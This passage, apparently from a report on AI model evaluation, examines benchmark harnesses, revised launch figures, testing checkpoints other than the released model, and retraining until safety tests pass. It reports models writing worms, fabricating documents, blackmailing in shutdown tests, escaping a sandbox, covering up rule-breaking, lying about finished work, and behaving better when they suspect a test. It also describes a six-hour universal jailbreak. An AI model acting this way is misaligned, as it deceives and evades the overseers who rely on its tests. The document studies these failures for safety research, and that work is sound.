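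The harness made a far larger difference. With OpenAI's settings and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did at max effort in the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before the launch, explains why. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages when the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize long records instead. On the public games, these two changes raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, from 13.3% to 38.3%.

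OpenAI argues that these settings better reflect what customers will experience because its own products use them. ARC Prize argues that the standard harness makes comparisons fair by giving every developer's model the same minimal interface. Both arguments seem reasonable, but they address different questions, and ARC Prize now reports both results.

The launch post's table compares Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

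The table also lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, although TNW reports that Opus 5 completed every level with a harness built by Nvidia. A footnote in the post discloses that Astra ran with OpenAI's harness, but not that Sol ran without it. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had repeated the mismatched figures, which suggests that the footnote wasn't enough even for technology journalists.

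Prompts raise the same issue. On FrontierCode, the software engineering test that penalizes unrequested changes, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to avoid unrelated cleanup and needless test files. OpenAI said that the instruction resembles what its coding product tells the model, and that it had not optimized the prompt for the test. Even with this instruction, Astra scored slightly lower than Claude Fable 5 on both versions of the test.

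OpenAI was selective about settings in its post, but it did include results on which Astra did clearly worse than a rival. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

For dangerous abilities, the highest score is the safer one to report. OpenAI tried to reach it on ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, by running Astra without its usual safeguards and removing the six-hour time limit.

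### The figures that changed after publication

OpenAI published the Astra post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, took it down, and republished it later that afternoon with different numbers. It told Forlini that the cause was a software bug, then said it was an internet outage, and finally said that it could not disclose the reason but that it was unrelated to the benchmarks. Forlini compared archived copies and found changes to five benchmarks. The table adds the figures from a later version of the post.

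| Score | First version | Changed to | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent-flaws version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
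| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |

Some of the changes made Astra look better. Its hallucination rate went from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, but its lead over Fable 5.1 briefly doubled from 10 points to 20. The percentages fit a test with 41 problems, which would mean that Fable 5.1 lost credit for four correct answers and later regained it.

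Other changes worked against OpenAI's marketing. Raising Sol's ExploitBench score made Astra's 39% look like a smaller advance. The HealthBench revisions raised the scores of Anthropic's Claude models. OpenAI had run those tests itself, so it could easily have left the lower scores in place.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of "a few percentage points", depending on the checkpoint, harness and run. The spokesperson also said the company had made fixes so that the figures were its best estimates for the available model. This could explain most of the changes in the table, but it is a poor explanation for a ten-point drop in a competitor's score. Noise is also a weak defence if the company kept the better of several runs.

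The explanations for the ExploitBench change are hard to reconcile. OpenAI told Forlini that it might go back to 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy, which would make 5.5% the fairer number for customers. The later version of the post does give 5.5%, but a footnote describes that figure as an artifact of a turn limit that real customers at max effort would not face, which would make 11.5% fairer.

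Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, connected the changes to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They also complained that the system card gives almost no information about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether a change from 4.2% to 2% could be due to chance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was less suspicious. He said that checkpoints, settings and grading are often still changing in the last days before a launch, and that companies should say what changed whenever they revise a score.

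The later version of the post supports Chen's reading. The hallucination, FrontierMath and ExploitBench scores all returned to their original values. The only lasting changes were higher HealthBench scores for two Anthropic models and a 0.2-point change for Astra on Terminal-Bench, far less than that test's standard error. A company deliberately improving its numbers would presumably have kept the improved scores. Haste is more likely, though the undisclosed reason for withdrawing the first version leaves some doubt.

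Even so, people who read the post on launch day saw some of the most flattering figures, and few will have gone back to check. OpenAI logs corrections on the system card, but the changes to the launch post became known because a reporter compared archived copies.

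## Testing one version and releasing another

The flattering scores for Llama 4 and o3 came from versions that customers couldn't get. In safety testing, the same mismatch can make a product look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it is. Developers often keep training a model while testers examine it, so the released version may be more capable than the one that passed.

Later training can also weaken safeguards. Training a model to stop refusing harmless requests may make it more likely to answer requests it should refuse. Later training can instead fix faults, so the old results make the finished model look worse than it is. A risk finding therefore applies to the checkpoint that was tested, and the developer needs a reason to extend it to the next one.

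### The o1 system card

In December 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It had released an earlier version, o1-preview, before that. Dylan Patel, a technology analyst, noticed that o1 was worse than o1-preview in many ways on OpenAI's own benchmarks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024), reproduces the online exchange that followed.

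An OpenAI employee who posts as "Roon" replied that OpenAI hadn't run some of the benchmarks on the release version, and that it had run its preparedness evaluations, the tests for catastrophic risks, on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. Roon wasn't sure why the company hadn't communicated this better. Asked why OpenAI didn't test the current version and revise the card, Roon answered that progress was so rapid that the company had to write more cards. Roon added that these evaluations were meant more to certify that models are not dangerous than to show off what they can do.

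Mowshowitz had already drafted a review that assumed the results were o1's, and he had found them hard to believe. On tests of nuclear knowledge and autonomous work, o1 had barely improved on o1-preview, yet METR had found that it performed about as well as people given two hours per task. He rewrote the review after learning of Roon's explanation. On December 11 he asked OpenAI which parts of the card covered the released model, and two days later he had no substantive answer. He mainly objected that OpenAI had published results for a weaker model under o1's name, in a document meant to check o1 for dangerous abilities. He also couldn't tell whether anyone had tested o1 pro, a more powerful mode.

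Roon's distinction between certifying and showcasing works against OpenAI. An outdated score does little harm in an advertisement if the product is better than promised. Certifying safety requires an upper limit on what the model can do, but OpenAI described its preparedness results as a lower bound. Testing a weaker checkpoint puts that bound even further below the released model's actual capabilities.

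Results from an earlier checkpoint can still support a release if they are far enough below the danger threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60%, the test has a standard error of 2 points, and the remaining training adds about 4 points, give or take 4. If the checkpoint scored 50%, the released model has roughly a 9% chance of being over the threshold. If the checkpoint scored 55%, the chance is about 41%, but a reader who thought the released model itself had scored 55% would estimate the chance at below 1%.

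The argument that old results carry over therefore depends on how much the model improved after it was tested. Roon's explanation suggests that o1 improved a good deal. Following instructions matters in almost any task where a model must use tools over many steps, so the gain was probably largest in hacking and autonomous work, the two areas where OpenAI had rated the risk "low". It had rated persuasion and weapons "medium". Mowshowitz thought the released o1 might deserve "medium" in more areas but would have been surprised by a "high". So the decision to release was probably sound, even if some of the published ratings were too low. OpenAI could have made a stronger case by running a few tests on both checkpoints and publishing the difference.

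Roon's account suggests that OpenAI included the old results out of haste. A company trying to mislead customers is unlikely to have chosen those results, because they made its new flagship look worse than its predecessor on launch day. The card was still misleading about risk, and readers learned why it contained old results only from an employee's posts.

### What OpenAI's later cards state

Four months later, OpenAI's *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) was more explicit. The company tested intermediate checkpoints during training, then ran a final round of automated tests on the versions it planned to launch. That addresses the main fault in the o1 case, but only for tests that a computer can run and grade quickly. METR spent 15 days testing earlier checkpoints. Human raters compared the models' answers to questions about images. They saw answers from several checkpoints of each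 model, and OpenAI pooled the ratings, so the result doesn't describe any single version.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) identifies the version behind many of its results. The outside testers in the table include two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They also include SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage.

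| Tester | Subject | Version tested |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ability to automate AI research | Final checkpoints |
| SecureBio | Biology | Two pre-release checkpoints that "differ slightly from the deployed model" |
| CAISI | Biology and hacking | A "representative launch checkpoint" and one with fewer refusals |
| UK AISI | Hacking | A "representative launch checkpoint" and one with fewer refusals |
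| UK AISI | Safeguards against hacking | A version with a configuration fault, not the final setup |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | A "representative checkpoint of the final model" |

This is much better than the o1 card, although "representative" is OpenAI's own judgment. Readers would need scores from both checkpoints on the same test to check it. SecureBio finished its work two weeks before the release and planned to repeat it on the deployed model, reporting any differences "as needed", so a rerun that found nothing new might never be published. A slight mismatch probably mattered little here, because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as "High" in biology and had applied the safeguards for that level.

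The gap in the safeguard testing is more serious. UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. This single method got harmful answers to every malicious hacking request OpenAI had provided. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't check whether the final setup worked because of the configuration fault. OpenAI reports that this setup blocked every verified high-severity hacking jailbreak from its other outside testing campaigns. That is good evidence that the setup blocks known attacks, but it doesn't show how long an expert would need to find a new one.

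A model can also change after its release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) notes that the company is "continually iterating" on its models and that scores for older models come from recent snapshots. The Astra card gives a similar warning. The "GPT-5.5" in a July table may therefore differ from the model launched in April, but the general notice doesn't specify which scores are affected. GPT-5.5's HealthBench results, including average answer length, are identical in the April and July cards, so OpenAI appears to have reused the old results for that test.

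When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it published a new assessment, so readers didn't have to assume that the July results still held. OpenAI ran the safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use the models at those settings. It ran the capability tests at maximum effort to find the upper limit of what the models can do. Each choice is reasonable, but someone who uses the model at maximum effort has capability results for that setting and no matching safety results.

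### Apollo's early test of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic faced the reverse problem with Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. It had hired Apollo to test an early snapshot for sabotage. Apollo found that the snapshot tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, all to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo judged that these attempts would probably have failed. But the snapshot schemed and deceived so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally.

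Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and explained that the snapshot was far too willing to obey harmful system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before users talk to it. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that included such prompts. It didn't think this was the only cause, and it needed several changes to the training to reduce the problem. It also pointed out that most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and that artificial details such as a company called "SocialMedia Co." made the absolute level of risk uncertain.

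Anthropic states in the card that it had no results from Apollo's tests for the final version of Claude Opus 4. Based on similar scenarios in its own automated audits, it believed the final model's behavior was now roughly in line with that of other deployed models. The US and UK government institutes tested Claude Opus 4 before release, but they focused on weapons, hacking and autonomy.

Anthropic may well have been right, since it had found a plausible cause and had seen the behavior improve. But testing the final model on similar scenarios is a weak substitute for repeating the original ones, because one behavior can change sharply while the rest stay about the same. When Apollo tested GPT-5.5 a year later, the model lied about finishing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 showed no deception on Apollo's other tests of this kind. Anthropic's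 own self-preservation tests also give reason for caution. According to the Claude Opus 4 card, the final model rarely took extreme actions such as blackmail in those tests, but did so more often than earlier models.

A severe fault can also hide subtler ones. If a snapshot obeys almost any harmful instruction, testers will see that failure everywhere and may miss other problems. Testing the repaired model too would have given Apollo a chance to find them.

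Anthropic disclosed the bad result. A careless reader could conclude that Apollo had condemned the released model, which would overstate the risk. A reader who accepts that Anthropic fixed the problem is relying on Anthropic's word, without confirmation from Apollo.

### "Pro" modes

A developer can also make a system more capable without further training. OpenAI sells "pro" versions of its main models that use parallel computing time to work on several lines of reasoning at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls the ordinary model's safety results "strong proxies" for the pro mode, and the company didn't repeat most of the tests on that mode. It did repeat the biology tests, because the extra computing time can raise scores and the ordinary model was already close to the "High" threshold.

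Parv Mahajan and a co-author objected to this practice in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 with a system card only for the ordinary model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, although the Pro version was probably the best in the world at several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk. Mahajan had found the problem by accident, after spending $6,000 on computing time to run a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. The Pro model scored noticeably higher, and Mahajan and the co-author could find no published safety results to compare the score with.

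A commenter replied that the pro versions seem to use the same weights as the ordinary ones, with extra software that generates several answers and selects the best. The authors then added a correction at the top of the post, accepting that pro "models" probably work this way, that the practice went back at least to o3-pro, and that other people had noticed it before them. They kept their recommendations because the whole system is more capable than the model alone. They still claim more in their title than they could know, since OpenAI may have run tests it didn't publish.

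The commenter thought OpenAI was reasoning that if a model is safe to release even when attackers build their own software around it, it must also be safe with OpenAI's software. This is a good argument if testers gave the ordinary model as much computing time as the pro mode uses. If they didn't, the pro mode can be much more capable than the tests showed. UK AISI found that GPT-5.5 solved 67% of its expert-level hacking tasks on a single attempt, but 90% when it had five attempts and needed only one success. The margins of error are wide (13 to 16 points), but a pro mode that could pick out its best attempt would get much of that gain.

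For GPT-5.5, OpenAI again used the ordinary model's results as proxies for the pro mode's, but tested the pro mode separately where it thought the difference could matter. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39% on a set of biochemistry tests, compared with 32% for the ordinary model. On questions about the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon, the ordinary model scored below the expert baseline of 80%, while the pro mode scored 81.67%. OpenAI reports the pro score in the text but not in the chart.

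The pro mode's margin over the baseline is tiny (49 correct answers out of 60 would give exactly that score), and OpenAI was already applying its strict biology safeguards to both versions, so the result changed nothing in this case. For a model without those safeguards, the same small difference could determine whether the developer had to add them. The argument for testing one version as a proxy for the other is stronger for refusals and honesty, because the same weights produce every candidate answer.

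### Scores before and after safeguards

Developers can also choose whether to report results from a model with or without its safeguards. A pre-mitigation result comes from the model without safeguards and estimates what someone could do after getting around them. A post-mitigation result comes from the protected model and measures how well the safeguards work. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) argues that either result alone can mislead, because the right response depends on both.

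| | Protected model refuses dangerous requests | Protected model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability without safeguards | Low risk, and probably safe even if anyone can download the weights | Possibly safe to release now, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| Dangerous ability without safeguards | Possibly safe to offer through the developer's own servers, if the weights are secure | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

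Bowen and colleagues reviewed the reports that leading developers had published by early 2025. Google had tested only the version of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards for dangerous abilities, and it said refusals had become more frequent but gave no rate. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but published no matching results with safeguards. Meta gave a single sentence on weapons risks for Llama 3.1 and didn't specify which version it had tested. DeepSeek and Alibaba reported almost nothing. The researchers considered the o1 card the best example because it compared results with and without safeguards in detail. Mowshowitz's complaint applies to those comparisons too, since a card can report both sets of results for an unreleased checkpoint.

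To show what the comparison adds, the team tested four released models. As a proxy for ability without safeguards, it used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were harmless enough that the models almost never refused them. GPT-4o then rewrote the questions as open requests, and the team kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o and o1 each answered 70 to 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of these requests, while o1 complied with only 10 to 15%. A report on ability alone would have made the two models look equally risky.

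With 39 requests, the standard error is between 5 and 8 percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish GPT-4o from o1 but too large to rank o1 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which complied about as rarely as o1. The researchers also acknowledge that the multiple-choice test is a rough substitute for testing an unprotected model.

One objection to their proposal is that a developer needs only one convincing argument for safety, either that the model can't do anything dangerous without safeguards or that it reliably refuses with them. Bowen and colleagues answer that the missing result is still needed for planning, because weak safeguards on a harmless model are a warning about the next one. The second argument also assumes that safeguards hold, and UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 is a reason to doubt that.

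Reporting results only for the protected model can hide what the model can do without those protections. In SecureBio's tests for the GPT-5 card, the protected model refused every prompt in the longer biology tasks, while the helpful-only version scored 0.975 out of 1 on one of them, Fragment Design. SecureBio found that the helpful-only version substantially outperformed experienced people overall, although it scored 0.15 on a laboratory automation task, below the human baseline of 0.22. Bowen and colleagues found that independent groups mostly tested protected models. Outside testers' access has since improved, and CAISI and UK AISI both had a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals.

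But an unprotected version doesn't always score highest. On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where refusals were rare or absent, GPT-5's ordinary checkpoint of July 13 scored 54% and the helpful-only one of July 26 scored 43%. For o3, the ordinary version scored 58% and the helpful-only version 46%. Each GPT-5 figure is an average of ten runs that varied by only about 3 points, so chance can't explain the gap between them. Removing the refusals may have made the model less accurate, or the two checkpoints may have differed in other ways.

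Anthropic made a similar substitution when it used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for much of its biology testing of Mythos 5.1. Where refusals are rare, a developer can guard against this error by testing both versions and judging the risk by the higher score.

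## Revising a model until it passes its safety tests

Developers test early snapshots partly to fix what they find. After Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic changed the training. But if a developer uses a test to guide training and keeps going until the score is good, the score may show only that the developer persisted.

### The argument about Claude 4

Anthropic first included a detailed alignment assessment in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. That year, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in an online discussion that such an assessment probably couldn't stop a misaligned model from reaching the public.

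Anthropic described running the same tests on many snapshots and using the results to steer further training, so that the model would pass all or most of them. Nostalgebraist inferred that the company would carry on until the model passed enough tests and then release that snapshot, though Anthropic hadn't stated this in the card. Under such a rule, every released model will have passed most of its tests, whether or not it is safe, so readers can't use the passes to judge its safety. The earlier calculation about repeated tries gave a milder version of this result.

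Two kinds of flawed model could pass the safety tests. One has aims its developer wouldn't accept, but recognizes the tests and behaves well so that it will be released. The other has learned to behave well in the tested situations but still has the fault in others. This second model may even be a snapshot that passed by chance, while other snapshots from the same training often fail similar tests.

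Nostalgebraist thought narrow repair was already common, since determined users could easily get around the refusals of every chatbot, including Claude. Nostalgebraist also thought Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to be concealing anything, but mostly for reasons outside the system card, and suspected that a company that had wrongly cleared a deceptive model would have published much the same document.

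### What the co-authors answered

Some of the assessment's co-authors replied in the same discussion. Their most direct answer was that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 knowing that it sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests, and had said so in the card. That is hard to reconcile with a rule of revising until everything passes. One co-author explained that nobody understood why the model chose blackmail. The only available fix was to train it on very similar cases, which Anthropic considered too narrow. In September 2026, the company again published an unflattering result when it released Mythos 5.1, even though the model had shown slightly more misaligned behavior than Opus 5 in Anthropic's automated audit.

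The same co-author first wrote that Anthropic had also made no attempt to fix Opus 4's tendency to take drastic action on its own initiative. The co-author later withdrew this because Anthropic had made some attempt, though it probably had little effect. If someone who helped write the assessment could get this wrong, readers of the card have little chance of knowing which faults the training targeted.

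The co-author also objected that most of the assessment didn't use a fixed set of tests. Staff and automated tools searched for new ways to make each snapshot misbehave, so a model couldn't pass by memorizing the cases. The co-author conceded that this only delays the problem compared with a fixed test, because a developer that revises a model until its best search finds nothing has still selected a model that defeats that search. But the co-author didn't think Anthropic had revised the model very heavily to pass the assessment.

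A second co-author described the actual rule as revising the model until staff were reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the launch. This is still a stopping rule, but it relies on staff judgment instead of a pass mark. Judgment helps because staff can discount a test they relied on heavily in training and give more weight to others. But Anthropic hadn't deliberately held back any test until the end, and outsiders can't see which results staff discounted.

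The second co-author's best point was that if Claude Opus 4 were hiding its aims, an earlier snapshot would very likely have revealed this, perhaps by misbehaving only in the most realistic tests. This answers part of the argument, because the evidence comes from snapshots that Anthropic didn't select. But it works only if the model deceived clumsily before it learned to deceive well, and if testers were looking for signs of deception during that period.

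The first co-author thought Claude Opus 4 lacked the ability to fake good behavior. Someone would have had to tell it the relevant facts about its situation, and it would often have revealed the plan in its written reasoning. For a 2025 model, this was probably a sufficient reply to the worry about concealment, but not to the one about narrow repair.

The co-authors also stressed that the assessment was never meant as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They rested the case for release mainly on Opus 4's inability to cause a catastrophe, together with safeguards against misuse. They thus accepted much of nostalgebraist's criticism but denied that the release depended on the assessment. Another participant objected that this amounts to promising a better procedure by the time models become dangerous.

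Nostalgebraist trusted Anthropic's judgment partly because its staff had seen far more than they published. The second co-author, on the other side of the debate, confirmed that informal probing had been more informative than a handful of big standard tests. Standard tests are much easier to document but also easier to train against, so the results that reach a card may be the ones that revision has weakened most as evidence.

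### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic later ran the experiment needed to test this argument. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used three tests designed to elicit misbehavior from a model. In one, an AI agent learns that a company plans to shut it down and finds compromising information about the engineer responsible. In another, the model has a chance to sabotage research, and in the third, it has a chance to frame someone for a crime.

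Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials designed to tempt it. Kutasov and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then rewrote the training answers so that the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, which lowered the rate to about 3%. Using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%. However, training on test-like cases didn't reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

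Training on a different kind of example did carry over. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, so the assistant had nothing to gain and no tools to misuse. After training on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of them, the model did as well on the three tests as it had with 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and it did better on the audits. Revising a model in response to test results can therefore fix the underlying problem, but the score on the original test doesn't show whether it has.

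Anthropic used the narrow method on two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, although it had rejected it for Opus 4. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, nearly matching Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero without any training on such scenarios. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, a difference that the blackmail scores didn't reveal. By Anthropic's account, a released model had the kind of narrow repair that nostalgebraist described, though its general behavior may still have been better than that of earlier models.

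Even the zero for Opus 4.5 has limits. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios, but newer models may have been trained on descriptions of them. Anthropic has also published case studies of agents in newly invented workplaces, where the failures included altering records and hiding a code change. A clean result on the blackmail scenarios is weak evidence that a model would avoid these failures.

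### Why developers hold tests back

A held-out evaluation is one whose results were not used to train, revise or choose the model. In the earlier example, where retraining only taught models to pass, a model that passed still had a 49% chance of being flawed. Suppose the developer then runs one fresh test, which sound and flawed models pass at their original rates of 90% and 20%. If the model passes that test too, its chance of being flawed drops to 18%, the same as after a single pass on a test nobody had trained against.

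Nostalgebraist asked for held-out tests that are run only on the final checkpoint, but recognized that if the model fails, the developer will try to fix it, and the test will then have guided the training too. A developer can reduce this influence by using such tests rarely, ideally once. To get an equally informative result after each failure, it needs a new test, and a realistic scenario can take days to build.

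By May 2026, Anthropic's practice had moved in this direction. Kutasov and colleagues describe a standard process in which staff look for the cause of a fault, try repairs, and prefer those that also improve scores on a test unlike the training data. They call the blackmail test held out because it differs from the training data in this way. It isn't held out under the stricter definition, because they compared many training methods by their scores on it and kept the best. That leaks much less information than training on the test cases, but it still inflates the chosen method's score somewhat, as picking the best of several noisy results always does.

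OpenAI followed the same reasoning when it tested Astra with attacks from an attacker model it hadn't used before. With the next version, OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse and then adjusted what the models would refuse, according to system card passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Disclosing this setback tells readers that OpenAI revised the models in response to jailbreak tests, so they can give more weight to results from attacks OpenAI hadn't seen before.

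### When real use was the held-out test

The Mythos Preview card gives the fullest account of intermediate versions. In February 2026, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before it let staff use an early version widely, the first time it had taken this precaution. The model passed, and internal use began on February 24. Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. During a test, a simulated user told one version to escape from a sandbox. It succeeded and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on public websites. When a researcher asked another version to stop one evaluation job, it stopped similar jobs belonging to every user. In rare cases, early versions broke a rule and tried to cover it up.

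Anthropic admits that it didn't know how risky these versions were when it approved them. It ran automated audits regularly during training, but they couldn't simulate the long sessions on networked computers where the problems occurred. In tests of the model's inclinations, every version looked safer than Claude Opus 4.6. A risky model can pass a safety test even if no one trained it against that test, because the test may leave out the situations that matter. Revising the model until it passes doesn't add those situations to the test.

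Anthropic adjusted the training several times with the incidents in mind and extended the audits. It believes the final version is greatly improved, and it found no clear cover-ups by that version. But even before these changes, cover-ups had turned up in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. At a rate of one in a million, a perfect monitor would have to check about 3 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding one. Finding none is therefore weak evidence of improvement unless Anthropic checked several million transcripts from the final version.

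Critics objected to the retraining itself. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accused Anthropic of superficially retraining until the warning signs disappeared and then calling the model aligned. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that the card was fairly clear that such methods wouldn't be good enough for superintelligence. Mowshowitz, whose *Claude Mythos* includes the exchange, took a middle position. He wrote that a current model would struggle to fool so many different tests, but that a model that came upon certain fairly simple strategies during training, without anyone noticing, would pass them all.

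Behavior alone can't show whether retraining removed a tendency or only its visible signs, but evidence from inside the model may help. Anthropic's interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, detected signs of concealment in the early versions during the cover-ups. If the same activity persisted in a retrained model that behaved well, that would support Soares's view. This is worth checking because, as Christiano and Wiblin (2026) say in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, models that developers penalize for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

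### When the model suspects a test

Keeping a test out of training protects against repairs that fix only the tested behavior, but a model that detects it is being tested can still behave well only during the test. In the calculation above, a flawed model that did this would pass the fresh test as often as a sound one, so the chance of a flaw after a pass would stay at 49%.

Recent models very often suspect they are being tested. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer from a policy think tank, cites earlier UK AISI results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Counting a model's spontaneous remarks, as Anthropic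 did for Claude Opus 4, can therefore badly underestimate awareness. The gap doesn't prove concealment, since a model may be able to recognize a test without having thought about it.

The claim that models cannot fake good behavior is also less well supported now. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic took these results as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

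A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line telling them it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this work very tentative, as it took a few days and covered a single task. A drop as large as Fable 5.2's would be enough to make a worrying result look reassuring. Even the 34% may understate how often Fable 5.2 would cheat in real use, because it could have suspected a test without the added line.

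Mythos 5.2 did much better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's sandbox test. Better training probably explains some of the improvement, but better recognition of tests could explain some too. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the Mythos 5.2 card gives readers little help in separating the two. Anthropic reported signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but it offered little or no estimate of whether that awareness made the choices better or worse. One way to find out is to suppress the internal activity that represents being in a test and see whether behavior changes, which Anthropic had already tried on Mythos Preview.

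A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In July 2026, during a UK AISI hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's developer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the scenario in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

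XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested. Both could have contributed, and the lower attack rate doesn't rule out either one.

More realistic tests would help. Nostalgebraist wanted testers to build whole simulated workplaces with cluttered file systems and believable colleagues, and the second co-author strongly agreed. Another participant doubted that this could work forever, because models keep getting better at inferring where a text came from. Until testers can rule out that a model suspects it is being tested, they learn more from a failure than from a pass. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even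 when the model's reasoning shows that it thought the situation was simulated. Mythos 5 targeted a real developer while thinking the situation was simulated.

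## Leaving unreleased models out of the record

Developers normally publish a system card only when they release a model, so the public record leaves out stronger models not yet released, models withheld because they seemed dangerous or misbehaved, and models abandoned as failures.

### The three missing groups

A developer that tests its models before launch will often have a stronger model than the public can use. In August 2025, AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* gave the example of an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in the world's leading mathematics competition but would not be released for months. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in a post that GPT-6 Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while outsiders couldn't use it, and that it had brought some plans forward by six months (quoted in Liberty, *Living One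 Model Ahead*, 2026). Sottiaux was promoting a model launched two days earlier, so six months may be an overestimate.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies now have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The article relies on more than two dozen mostly anonymous sources, but public evidence supports it. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

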